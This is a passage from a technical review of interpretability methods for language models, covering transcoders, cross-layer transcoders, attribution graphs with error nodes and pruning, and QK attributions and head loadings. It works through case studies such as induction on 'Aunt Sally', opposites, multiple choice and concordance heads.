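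Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap to SAEs by calculating effects with a different method, RelP. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of each neuron's activation function, and takes a single gradient through the resulting linear model. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the original model's behaviour almost completely. They tested the circuits by ablation in the original model, so this result does not depend on the linear approximation being accurate.

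RelP can also separate direct from total effects between neurons. It gives one neuron's total effect on another if the gradient can pass through the MLPs between them. Blocking the gradient at those MLPs leaves only paths through the residual stream and the OV circuits, which gives the direct effect. Connections chosen by direct effect gave more faithful circuits.

The researchers found groups of neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for capitals when the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with other states' capitals. Changing the strength of a single neuron associated with capitals made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 examples.

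The formulas for the two routes also work for neurons, without a learned dictionary, because a neuron has a write direction and at least an approximate read direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its read and write directions both closely matched those of the same neuron. In late layers, these copies accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in most of the 13 transcoders they examined.

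The other features were less reliable. The researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each, differing only in their random starting values. Only about 22,000 features appeared in both, and about half of those were copies of neurons. The researchers also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The copied neurons alone scored the same, while the other features alone scored only about 0.05. This weakens the case for effects traced through those other features, because e·d is meant to represent how the real MLP responds to an early feature. The comparison covers only small changes, so it does not settle what removing a feature entirely would do.

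Transcoders still reconstruct an MLP's output more accurately than a small set of active neurons does, and they can represent narrower concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Features that copy neurons are also rare in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from near zero there to over half by the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore suggest that transcoders may be better for studying early layers. However, their test with different starting values used layer 22, so it is unclear how many early features would reappear after retraining.

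## Attribution graphs and indirect influence with attention held fixed, 2025

In 2024, researchers built feature circuits by tracing the strongest contributors to a feature back through the model, a few at a time. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach by calculating all the linear effects between the features active on a prompt and adding up a feature's influence along every path to the output. They call the result an attribution graph. They made these graphs for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

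### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder feature reads the input of one MLP and writes to the output of the same MLP. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also reads at one layer, but it has a separate write direction for that layer and for every later one. With x(ℓ) as the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have activations

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The CLT's estimate of an MLP's output adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

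ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Training minimises the reconstruction error at all layers together, plus a penalty for active features. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235.

Ameisen and colleagues chose the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) because models often strengthen the same feature over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, while the CLT collapsed them into features in layer 1. Influence that is indirect in the per-layer graph is therefore direct in the CLT graph, although the model and the prompt are the same.

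### A linear model of one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the CLT's estimate of its output produces a replacement model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones.

Reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues make three corrections when they study a particular prompt:

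1. They add the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's estimate at every position. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes.
2. They fix all attention patterns at their values from the real run.
3. They fix the normalisation factors in the same way.

By construction, the corrected model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt, so this match is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

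The features' thresholds are now the only nonlinear steps. Each feature's input is a sum of terms from token embeddings, error nodes and earlier features, and each term is one edge in the graph.

### What a direct edge contains

The edge from a source feature to a target feature is the source's activation times a weight:

edge = a · w, with w = Σ e · J(ℓ) d(ℓ), summed over layers ℓ

Here d(ℓ) is the source's write direction at layer ℓ, and e is the target's read direction. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. The matrix J(ℓ) combines all the linear routes from layer ℓ to the target. At each layer on the way, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by an attention weight and W_OV.

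For example, a source feature at layer 2 might have activation 3, and the target might read at layer 5 in the same position. If the source's write directions at layers 2, 3 and 4 have dot products of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 with e, the residual stream alone contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the edge. Any attention heads that carry the feature to the target add their contributions to the same edge.

A direct edge passes through no other feature, but it can run through many attention heads and can even connect layer 0 to a logit, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a source and a target three layers apart have 13³ = 2,197 possible sequences of heads and skipped layers between them, not counting token positions, and a single edge sums over all of them. One backward pass from the target, with gradients blocked at the MLPs, attention patterns and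 normalisation factors, gives all the edges into that target.

### Adding up all paths

Suppose a graph has three nodes: a source feature, a middle feature and a logit. Raising the source's activation by 1 raises the middle feature by 0.5 and, through the direct edge, the logit by 0.2. Raising the middle feature by 1 raises the logit by 0.6. These numbers form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each origin:

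| | From source | From middle | From logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| To source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| To logit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Multiplying A by itself gives the effects along two-step paths. The only such path runs from the source through the middle feature to the logit, so A² has a single nonzero entry, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. There are no three-step paths, so A³ is zero. The source's direct effect on the logit is 0.2, its indirect effect is 0.3 and its total effect is 0.5, as long as the middle feature stays above its threshold.

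For a larger graph, the sum over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The formula works because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I. The series always ends, since edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues call B the indirect influence matrix, but it includes the direct edges as well. Subtracting A leaves only the paths that pass through other nodes.

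### Pruning and unsigned scores

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues calculate B from a normalized version of A. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. Each entry is then a share of the target's input, and each row sums to 1 unless the node has no inputs. A node's score is its influence on the logits in this version of B, weighted by the probability of each output token.

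By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

These scores do not measure causal effects because the absolute values remove the signs. In the three-node example, suppose the direct weight is −0.3 instead of 0.2 and the source has activation 1. The middle feature, which has no other input, then has activation 0.5 and adds 0.3 to the logit. The direct edge subtracts 0.3, so the source's total effect is zero. But in the normalised matrix, the direct edge and the middle feature each supply half of the logit's input, and the source supplies all of the middle feature's input. The source's score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the highest possible.

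The scores also don't measure the size of an effect. If both edges into the logit were ten times as strong, their shares and the source's score would stay the same.

### Early features with both kinds of path

On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. In the attribution graph, features for Michael Jordan activate basketball features, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit. The Michael Jordan features also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit. Since the name comes before the final token, these edges must run through attention heads. This is consistent with Anthropic's 2024 finding that heads turn sport features into the names of sports. Another path starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general.

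Ameisen and colleagues also used the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", to help separate direct effects from indirect ones. Features for "Analytics" have a direct edge to the "DAG" logit, but they contribute mostly through features in layer 13 and later that promote acronyms with an A in the right place. They suppressed the "Analytics" features with constrained patching, which changes a feature's contributions to all MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and holds those outputs fixed. When the range ends before layer 13, the later acronym features can respond to the change. The effect on the logit shrinks as the range extends towards the final layer because the acronym features inside the range can't respond.

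In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found two paths behind Haiku's answer to "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and the other goes directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated this test on Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. This is good evidence that the state features can control the answer, but such strong interventions do not measure how much of the original answer came through those features and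 how much through the shortcut.

### Testing the predicted effects

To test the influence scores more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The scores predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edges alone did, so the longer paths help predict a feature's effect. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of removing the earlier feature was 0.72.

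They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the original model and in its linear approximation. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement became much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes, possibly because the approximation holds the normalisation factors fixed. Long indirect paths are therefore less reliable than short ones.

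Interventions on single edges provide limited evidence. When attention is frozen and constrained patching extends up to the target's layer, the intervention repeats the calculation that produced the direct edge, so the two must agree. The informative results are the effects downstream of the target, particularly on the output. These experiments also hold attention patterns fixed, so they cannot detect an effect that a feature has by changing where heads attend.

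### Weights across prompts and interference

An attribution graph applies to one prompt, but virtual weights are the same on all prompts. Between two CLT features, the virtual weight is

V = e · Σ d(ℓ), summed over the layers from the source up to the target.

In the earlier example this is 0.4. It covers only the route through the residual stream.

The main obstacle to using these weights is interference, as in the link from "IN" to "utions". Many of the largest weights for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to apparently unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues checked the weights of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest millionth of positive weights, many connected features that were never active at the same time. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that avoiding this problem was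 their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues propose a correction called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). With aᵢ for the source's activation and aⱼ for the target's, it is

TWERA = V · E[aⱼ aᵢ] / E[aⱼ],

where E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by how active the target is. For instance, if the target has activation 3 on two of 100 tokens and the source has activation 2 on one of those two, the fraction is 0.06 / 0.06 = 1. A virtual weight of 0.2 then stays at 0.2. Another source with a weight of 0.9 that is never active with the target gets a TWERA of zero.

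For the game feature, this ranking placed many more connections that made sense near the top. However, some extremely small virtual weights also received high scores, so TWERA does more than filter out interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA depends on the dataset, which makes it a less reliable measure of the weights. TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together and their TWERA is zero, however important the connection is.

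*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared several ways of ranking the 128 × 128 matrix of virtual weights in the toy model of Olah and colleagues. It kept the highest-ranked weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss. A learned ranking best separated useful weights from interference, and some of the reduced models had a lower loss than the full one. Ranking by TWERA or by the raw weights did worse. Turner, Wu and Batson likewise found both helpful and harmful weights of every size in their small transformer.

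Restricting the analysis to one task also makes connections easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and found that most of the connections between them were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 promoted features for sums ending in 5.

### Open-source tools and a replication in GPT-2

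Hanna and colleagues released *circuit-tracer*, a library that calculates and displays attribution graphs and lets users change features to test them. It works with both CLTs and per-layer transcoders, and at publication it had been tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its PyPI page also lists a CLT for the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS. By August 2025, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia, according to a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

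Training a CLT is the compute-intensive step, because each feature needs a write direction for every later layer. The library *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. About 79 features were active per token, and the CLT's token accuracy was 59%. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the CLT on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", for which earlier research had found neurons that promote later years.

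The most influential features also promoted larger numbers, but many depended less on the starting year than the neurons did. One mainly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 after 90. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire measured only each feature's direct effect on the logits, which left out any correction that arises when features act through one another. It suggests that this may explain why some features looked less sensitive to the starting year than the texts that activated them implied.

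### Error nodes

Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so a path that reaches one cannot be traced back further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had activated the refusal features.

The replacement score measures the share of influence on the logits that starts at token embeddings rather than error nodes. On one prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Larger dictionaries raised the scores, but with diminishing returns. The joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describes an attempt to improve GPT-2 transcoders by training them to match the model's final predictions. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

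Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes. They treat each graph as a hypothesis to test in the original model.

### Transcoders that compute the answer differently

A transcoder with a small error can also be misleading, because it may produce the right output by a different method from the model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a model that outputs the absolute value of each input. The model uses two neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative values, and a transcoder normally recovers them.

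Olah then made one vector, with 1 in the first three entries and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detected this vector and produced all three outputs. This lowered the sparsity penalty, because one active feature replaced three. But it makes each output appear to depend on all three inputs, when in the real model each depends on only one.

Training the transcoder to match how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs removed the memorised feature. Olah offers this only as a possible remedy, because superposition may make an exact match undesirable in real models. Olah also argues that transcoders can diverge only to a limited extent from the model, because they must reproduce its state after each step.

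That limit is weaker for CLTs, whose early features can write a later layer's output without using the intermediate result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a two-layer model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The model's first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. According to the LessWrong post on this work, the CLT reproduced the model's outputs for all 16 inputs without activating any second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. The CLT therefore shows the first layer's effect on the output as direct, although in the model it is entirely indirect.

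The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of a feature's write directions. Writing to N layers with equal strength therefore incurs only √N times the penalty of writing to one. Extending an active early feature can add less to the penalty than activating a new one later.

The same bias may affect CLTs for real models. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top logit came from features in the first two layers with a CLT, but they were spread evenly over the layers with per-layer transcoders. The two methods also gave different explanations for why the model writes "sell" at one point in the MIT software licence. The CLT graph suggested pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph included general features for present-tense verbs. The model does seem to use those features, since suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a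 similar effect on an invented licence.

The LessWrong post acknowledges that without a known correct circuit, the CLT's account of the licence could still be correct. Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that CLTs can hide real intermediate steps. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the CLT graph did not. A large direct edge from an early CLT feature therefore needs a further test, such as blocking the suspected intermediate step in the original model.

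### Missing attention circuits

Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which their graphs are "essentially useless" because they omit influence through QK circuits. One is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features on that option, but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A separate investigation found three features that mark correct answers and play a crucial role. Similarly, the word "National" had almost no influence in the "DAG" graph, perhaps because it acted mainly by changing attention.

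Ameisen and colleagues suggested dividing each attention score among pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, although the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Later in 2025, Kamath and colleagues added these pairwise contributions to attribution graphs. Other researchers have built replacement models that include attention.

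## Why a head attends: QK attributions and head loadings, 2025

When a model completes the prompt ending "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", an attribution graph with frozen attention shows a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. The edge means that attention heads copied the name, but it does not identify those heads or show why they attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

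In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had already concluded that the main unsolved problem was explaining why models attend where they do. They had trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs and multitoken transcoders (sparse substitutes for attention layers), but both methods take the model's attention patterns as given. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues added two measurements to attribution graphs. QK attributions break down a head's attention score into contributions from features, and head loadings measure how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph.

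### An attention score as a sum over pairs of features

Elhage and colleagues split a head's score, x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), by writing the streams at the query position i and the key position j as embeddings plus the outputs of earlier heads. Kamath and colleagues instead write each stream as a sum of sparse autoencoder features:

x(i) = Σ aₘ(i) dₘ + b + ε(i), summed over features m,

where aₘ(i) is a feature's activation, dₘ is its direction, b is the autoencoder's bias and ε(i) is its error. Substituting this for both vectors and multiplying out gives

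s(i, j) = Σ aₘ(i) aₙ(j) · dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ, summed over all pairs m, n
 + Σ aₘ(i) · dₘᵀ W_QK (b + ε(j)), summed over query-side features m
 + Σ aₙ(j) · (b + ε(i))ᵀ W_QK dₙ, summed over key-side features n
 + (b + ε(i))ᵀ W_QK (b + ε(j)).

The terms add up exactly to the score because they include the errors. Each term in the first line pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position, and is zero unless both are active.

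For example, suppose two features are active on each side, with their activations in brackets. Each product in the table is the pair's two activations multiplied by its weight, dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ.

| | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (3) | Key: first name (2) | Query feature's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: an aunt's name comes next (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Query: title before a name (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.7 |
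| Key feature's total | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

If the terms involving only biases and errors add 0.5, the score is 4.0. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key lowers it by 2.1, and removing the first query feature lowers it by 2.8. Removing both lowers it by only 2.5, because both totals include their shared term of 2.4. One can therefore add the totals within the query side or within the key side, but adding query totals to key totals counts every pair twice.

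With 50 active features, a bias and an error on each side, a single head has 52² = 2,704 terms for each pair of positions, so Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and read the largest. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the pairs and the totals for sparse substitutes for attention heads in an open model, Qwen3-1.7B.

### Normalisation and distance

Kamath and colleagues account for normalisation by first passing each feature's direction through a linear approximation of it. If the approximation holds the normalisation factors σ(i) and σ(j) fixed, it divides each pair's term by σ(i)σ(j) and, like direct logit attribution, omits any effect a feature has on those factors.

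Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The score then depends on positional information that is not in the residual stream. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, derive its exact form. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the positions. In the notation used here, the score is

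s(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K x(j),

where R is the combined rotation, so the head in effect has a different QK matrix for each distance. Suppose a query feature and a key feature map to the same two-dimensional unit vector and have activations of 1. The pair contributes 1 to the score if the positions coincide, 0.5 at a distance that rotates one vector by 60 degrees relative to the other, and −0.5 at a distance that rotates it by 120 degrees.

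Franco and colleagues also show that one can move the rotations, and any biases the model adds to its queries and keys, into the stream vectors. This leaves one fixed QK matrix per head and is exact as long as the query and key matrices have full rank.

### From a score to an attention weight

A list of QK attributions explains a score, but a head's output depends on the attention weights, and the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all visible positions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, give the exact relation for a change in scores. If the old weights are w and the score at position j changes by Δs(j), the new weight is

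w′(j) = w(j) e^(Δs(j)) / Σ w(k) e^(Δs(k)), summed over all visible positions k.

Adding the same amount to every score therefore changes nothing. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4.0 and the only other candidate has a score of 2.0, so "Sally" gets a weight of 0.88. A query feature might contribute 1.0 to the score for "Sally". What happens when an analyst removes the feature depends on its contribution to the other candidate:

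| Contribution to "Sally" | Contribution to the other candidate | Weight on "Sally" after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 |

The attribution at "Sally" is 1.0 in all three cases, yet the feature raises the attention to "Sally" in one, has no effect in another and lowers it in the third. For the same reason, a query feature's term with the key-side bias b cannot affect attention, however large it is, because it is the same at every key position and cancels out (leaving aside normalisation and rotary positions). The query-side bias can affect attention because its terms with key features vary between positions.

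*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the underlying asymmetry between keys and queries. Each query distributes a fixed total of attention across the keys, but the attention a key receives from all queries has no fixed total. A key feature can affect attention by changing only its own position's score, whereas a query feature enters the scores of all positions and can affect attention only by changing the differences between them.

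Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, for every key position, so their results cover the positions that compete for a head's attention. But they have to find the competitors that matter by hand. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe the kind of rule this can miss. A head can attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B, by giving A a higher score. The attributions for B would look the same whether or not A was in the text. Franco and colleagues avoid part of this problem by ranking contributions by their effect on the attention weight, recalculated with all the competing positions.

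### Which heads carry an edge

An analyst has to identify which heads carry an edge before knowing which attention patterns need explaining. Identifying them is impractical in a graph built from transcoders, because the number of head sequences behind an edge grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call checkpointing, in which autoencoders on the residual stream limit each edge to one layer so that no edge passes through a chain of heads.

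They also tried checkpointing with autoencoders on the attention outputs and with multitoken transcoders. In both cases, reconstruction errors accumulated in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions. Autoencoders on the residual stream itself avoid this accumulation because they reconstruct the stream anew at each layer. But without transcoders, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so attributions through the MLPs are local gradients, which may be hard to interpret or apply only to the prompt being studied.

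Head loadings divide up the attention part of an edge, leaving aside the parts that the MLP and the residual stream carry. For a source feature at position j and a target feature at position i in the next layer, the attention part is

Σ a_s a_t · Aʰ(i, j) · (d_tᵀ W_OVʰ d_s), summed over heads h,

where a_s and a_t are the two activations, d_s and d_t are the features' directions, and Aʰ(i, j) is the attention weight. Each term is one head's loading. The formula measures how far the head's copy of the source points along the target's direction. It uses the direction the autoencoder writes, not the one it reads, because the autoencoder is only a tool for finding activations and its read directions are not part of the model's computation.

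Suppose the source has activation 2, the target has activation 1.5, and three heads could carry the edge:

| Head | Attention weight | d_tᵀ W_OV d_s | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.20 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | 3 × 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.18 |

Head A accounts for almost the whole edge. Head B's OV circuit suits the edge slightly better, but head B hardly attends to the source. Head C attends to the source strongly but copies something else. The relevant QK attributions for this edge are therefore head A's. However, a loading uses the attention weight from the actual run, so it doesn't show which other head would account for the edge if head A attended elsewhere.

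### From "Aunt" to "Sally"

On the induction prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the edges from the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote saying "Sally". The QK attributions showed that these heads searched both for names in general and, more specifically, for the names of aunts and uncles.

To test this, they chose the heads with the highest loadings, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and changed the strength of the aunt-or-uncle features on the "Sally" token. They made the change only in the keys of those heads, so the heads could still copy everything on the token. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

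The experiment needed many heads, probably because of self-repair. When some heads stopped attending to "Sally", later ones seemed to start. Fewer than half as many heads were enough when the attention patterns of all other heads were frozen.

Another set of heads had already moved the information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. Most of the edges between the two tokens connected an "Aunt" feature to a feature for a token that follows "Aunt". The heads that carried these edges attended from features for first names to features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads therefore seem to find the title partly by its meaning, though they fill the role of the previous-token head in the simple account of induction. Position must matter too, since a name should go with the nearest title, but the analysis left out positional information.

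The feature on the first "Aunt" therefore affects the answer by K-composition, as in simpler induction heads. One set of heads copies the feature to "Sally", and a later set uses it in the keys to find the name. Analyzing only the OV circuits would show both copying steps but not the connection between them.

More than one pair of features can drive the same attention. When the prompt mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended in "Aunt Mary", the model predicted "Sue". Query-side features for "Mary" matched key-side features for a token after "Mary", and features for an aunt's or uncle's name matched on both the query and key sides. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributed little, so the attention score does not reduce to one query property multiplied by one key property. The query-side bias also favoured names in general, so these heads seem inclined to attend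 to names whatever the query contains.

### Opposites

Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, which suggested that certain heads reverse meanings. It didn't show why these heads did so on this prompt.

Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carried these edges. Features for the idea of an opposite contributed on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

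The word "contraire" thus determines whether the heads turn "small" into "large", while "petit" provides the content they transform. The experiments support this account but use only one sentence, so they don't establish whether the same heads reverse other words.

### Multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues also returned to the multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The earlier graph could not show how the model chose option B, 1945. The heads attend to that option because features that mark a correct answer interact positively with query-side features indicating that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The "correct answer" features also interact positively with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions.

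The researchers tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features in the keys of option B and, in further runs, adding these features to the keys of option A or C. They report that the resulting changes in the model's answer support the mechanism.

The researchers then tried to explain where the "correct answer" features came from. The graph pointed to features on the same token for 1945 as the end of the war, and to features in the question for the end of World War II. But error nodes hid most of the input from other tokens, and the analysis ended there. It therefore explains how Haiku finds the option it has marked as correct, but not how it recognises 1945 as the right year.

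Later work suggests that multiple choice is only one use of these heads. Luger and colleagues examined the text on which one of them was most active and found no multiple-choice questions. The head also retrieved the relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogues. Its OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the chosen token, while the features that served as queries and keys differed in each case. The marks for relevant content were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them to similar keys. Luger and colleagues think the head performs one general function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

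Features can also lower a head's attention to the correct option. In a November 2025 update, Anthropic studied questions that came with a statement of harmful intent, which Haiku often answered incorrectly. For these heads, the interaction between harm features on the key side and a refusal feature on the query side was negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. Those features still raised the score, but the negative terms for other pairs at the same position lowered it.

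### Checking whether a statement is true

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the question says red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to first work out the colour of bananas and then compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

The answer "Yes" traced back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features received strong input from the "banana" token, where the active features included generic ones for nouns. These inputs differed slightly between the two prompts, but the differences did not explain the opposite answers.

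The head loadings did explain them. The heads that the researchers call concordance heads carried the edge in the yellow case, and those they call discordance heads carried it in the red case. Both kinds can attend from the stated colour to "banana". The pair of yellow and banana features raised the attention scores of concordance heads and lowered those of discordance heads, and the pair of red and banana features did the reverse.

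A simplified calculation shows why an OV-only account misses this. Suppose the banana features add 2 to the "Yes" logit when a concordance head attends fully to them, and subtract 2 when a discordance head does.

| Stated colour | Concordance head's attention | Discordance head's attention | Effect on "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4 |

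Changing the colour lowers the logit by 2.8, although both heads copy the same banana features in both cases. If attention were frozen, the colour would have no effect through these heads, because it affects them only through their queries.

On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a red feature and weakened a yellow one in the query inputs of these heads. The concordance heads then paid less attention to "banana", the discordance heads paid more, and even moderate interventions changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was also enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is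 enough to reject it.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A query-side feature for numbers five apart interacted with features for the second number. This interaction raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads when the second number was 5, and did the opposite when it was 6. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum and then compared it with 23.

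The heads' weights fit this account. Interactions between features were mostly positive in the QK matrices of concordance heads and mostly negative in those of discordance heads. The matrices' eigenvalues, which do not depend on any choice of features, followed the same pattern. It is still unknown how many properties these heads can check and exactly what content their OV circuits turn into a judgement.

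### Rhymes and the odd one out

*HeadVis* is an interactive tool that combines QK attributions with the text on which a head is most active. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues used it to study a head in Haiku that performs a loose kind of induction in poems. In one example, a line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam". At the end of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before.

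The largest QK attribution paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The largest OV attribution ran from a line-break feature to a feature that promotes another line break. The head therefore copies like an ordinary induction head, but matches sounds instead of identical tokens. The sound features determine where the head attends but aren't part of the main content it copies, so an OV-only account would trace the predicted line break to an earlier one and leave out the rhyme.

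In another head, an early feature acted through the key of an apparently unrelated word. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The main contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambian feature at "a".

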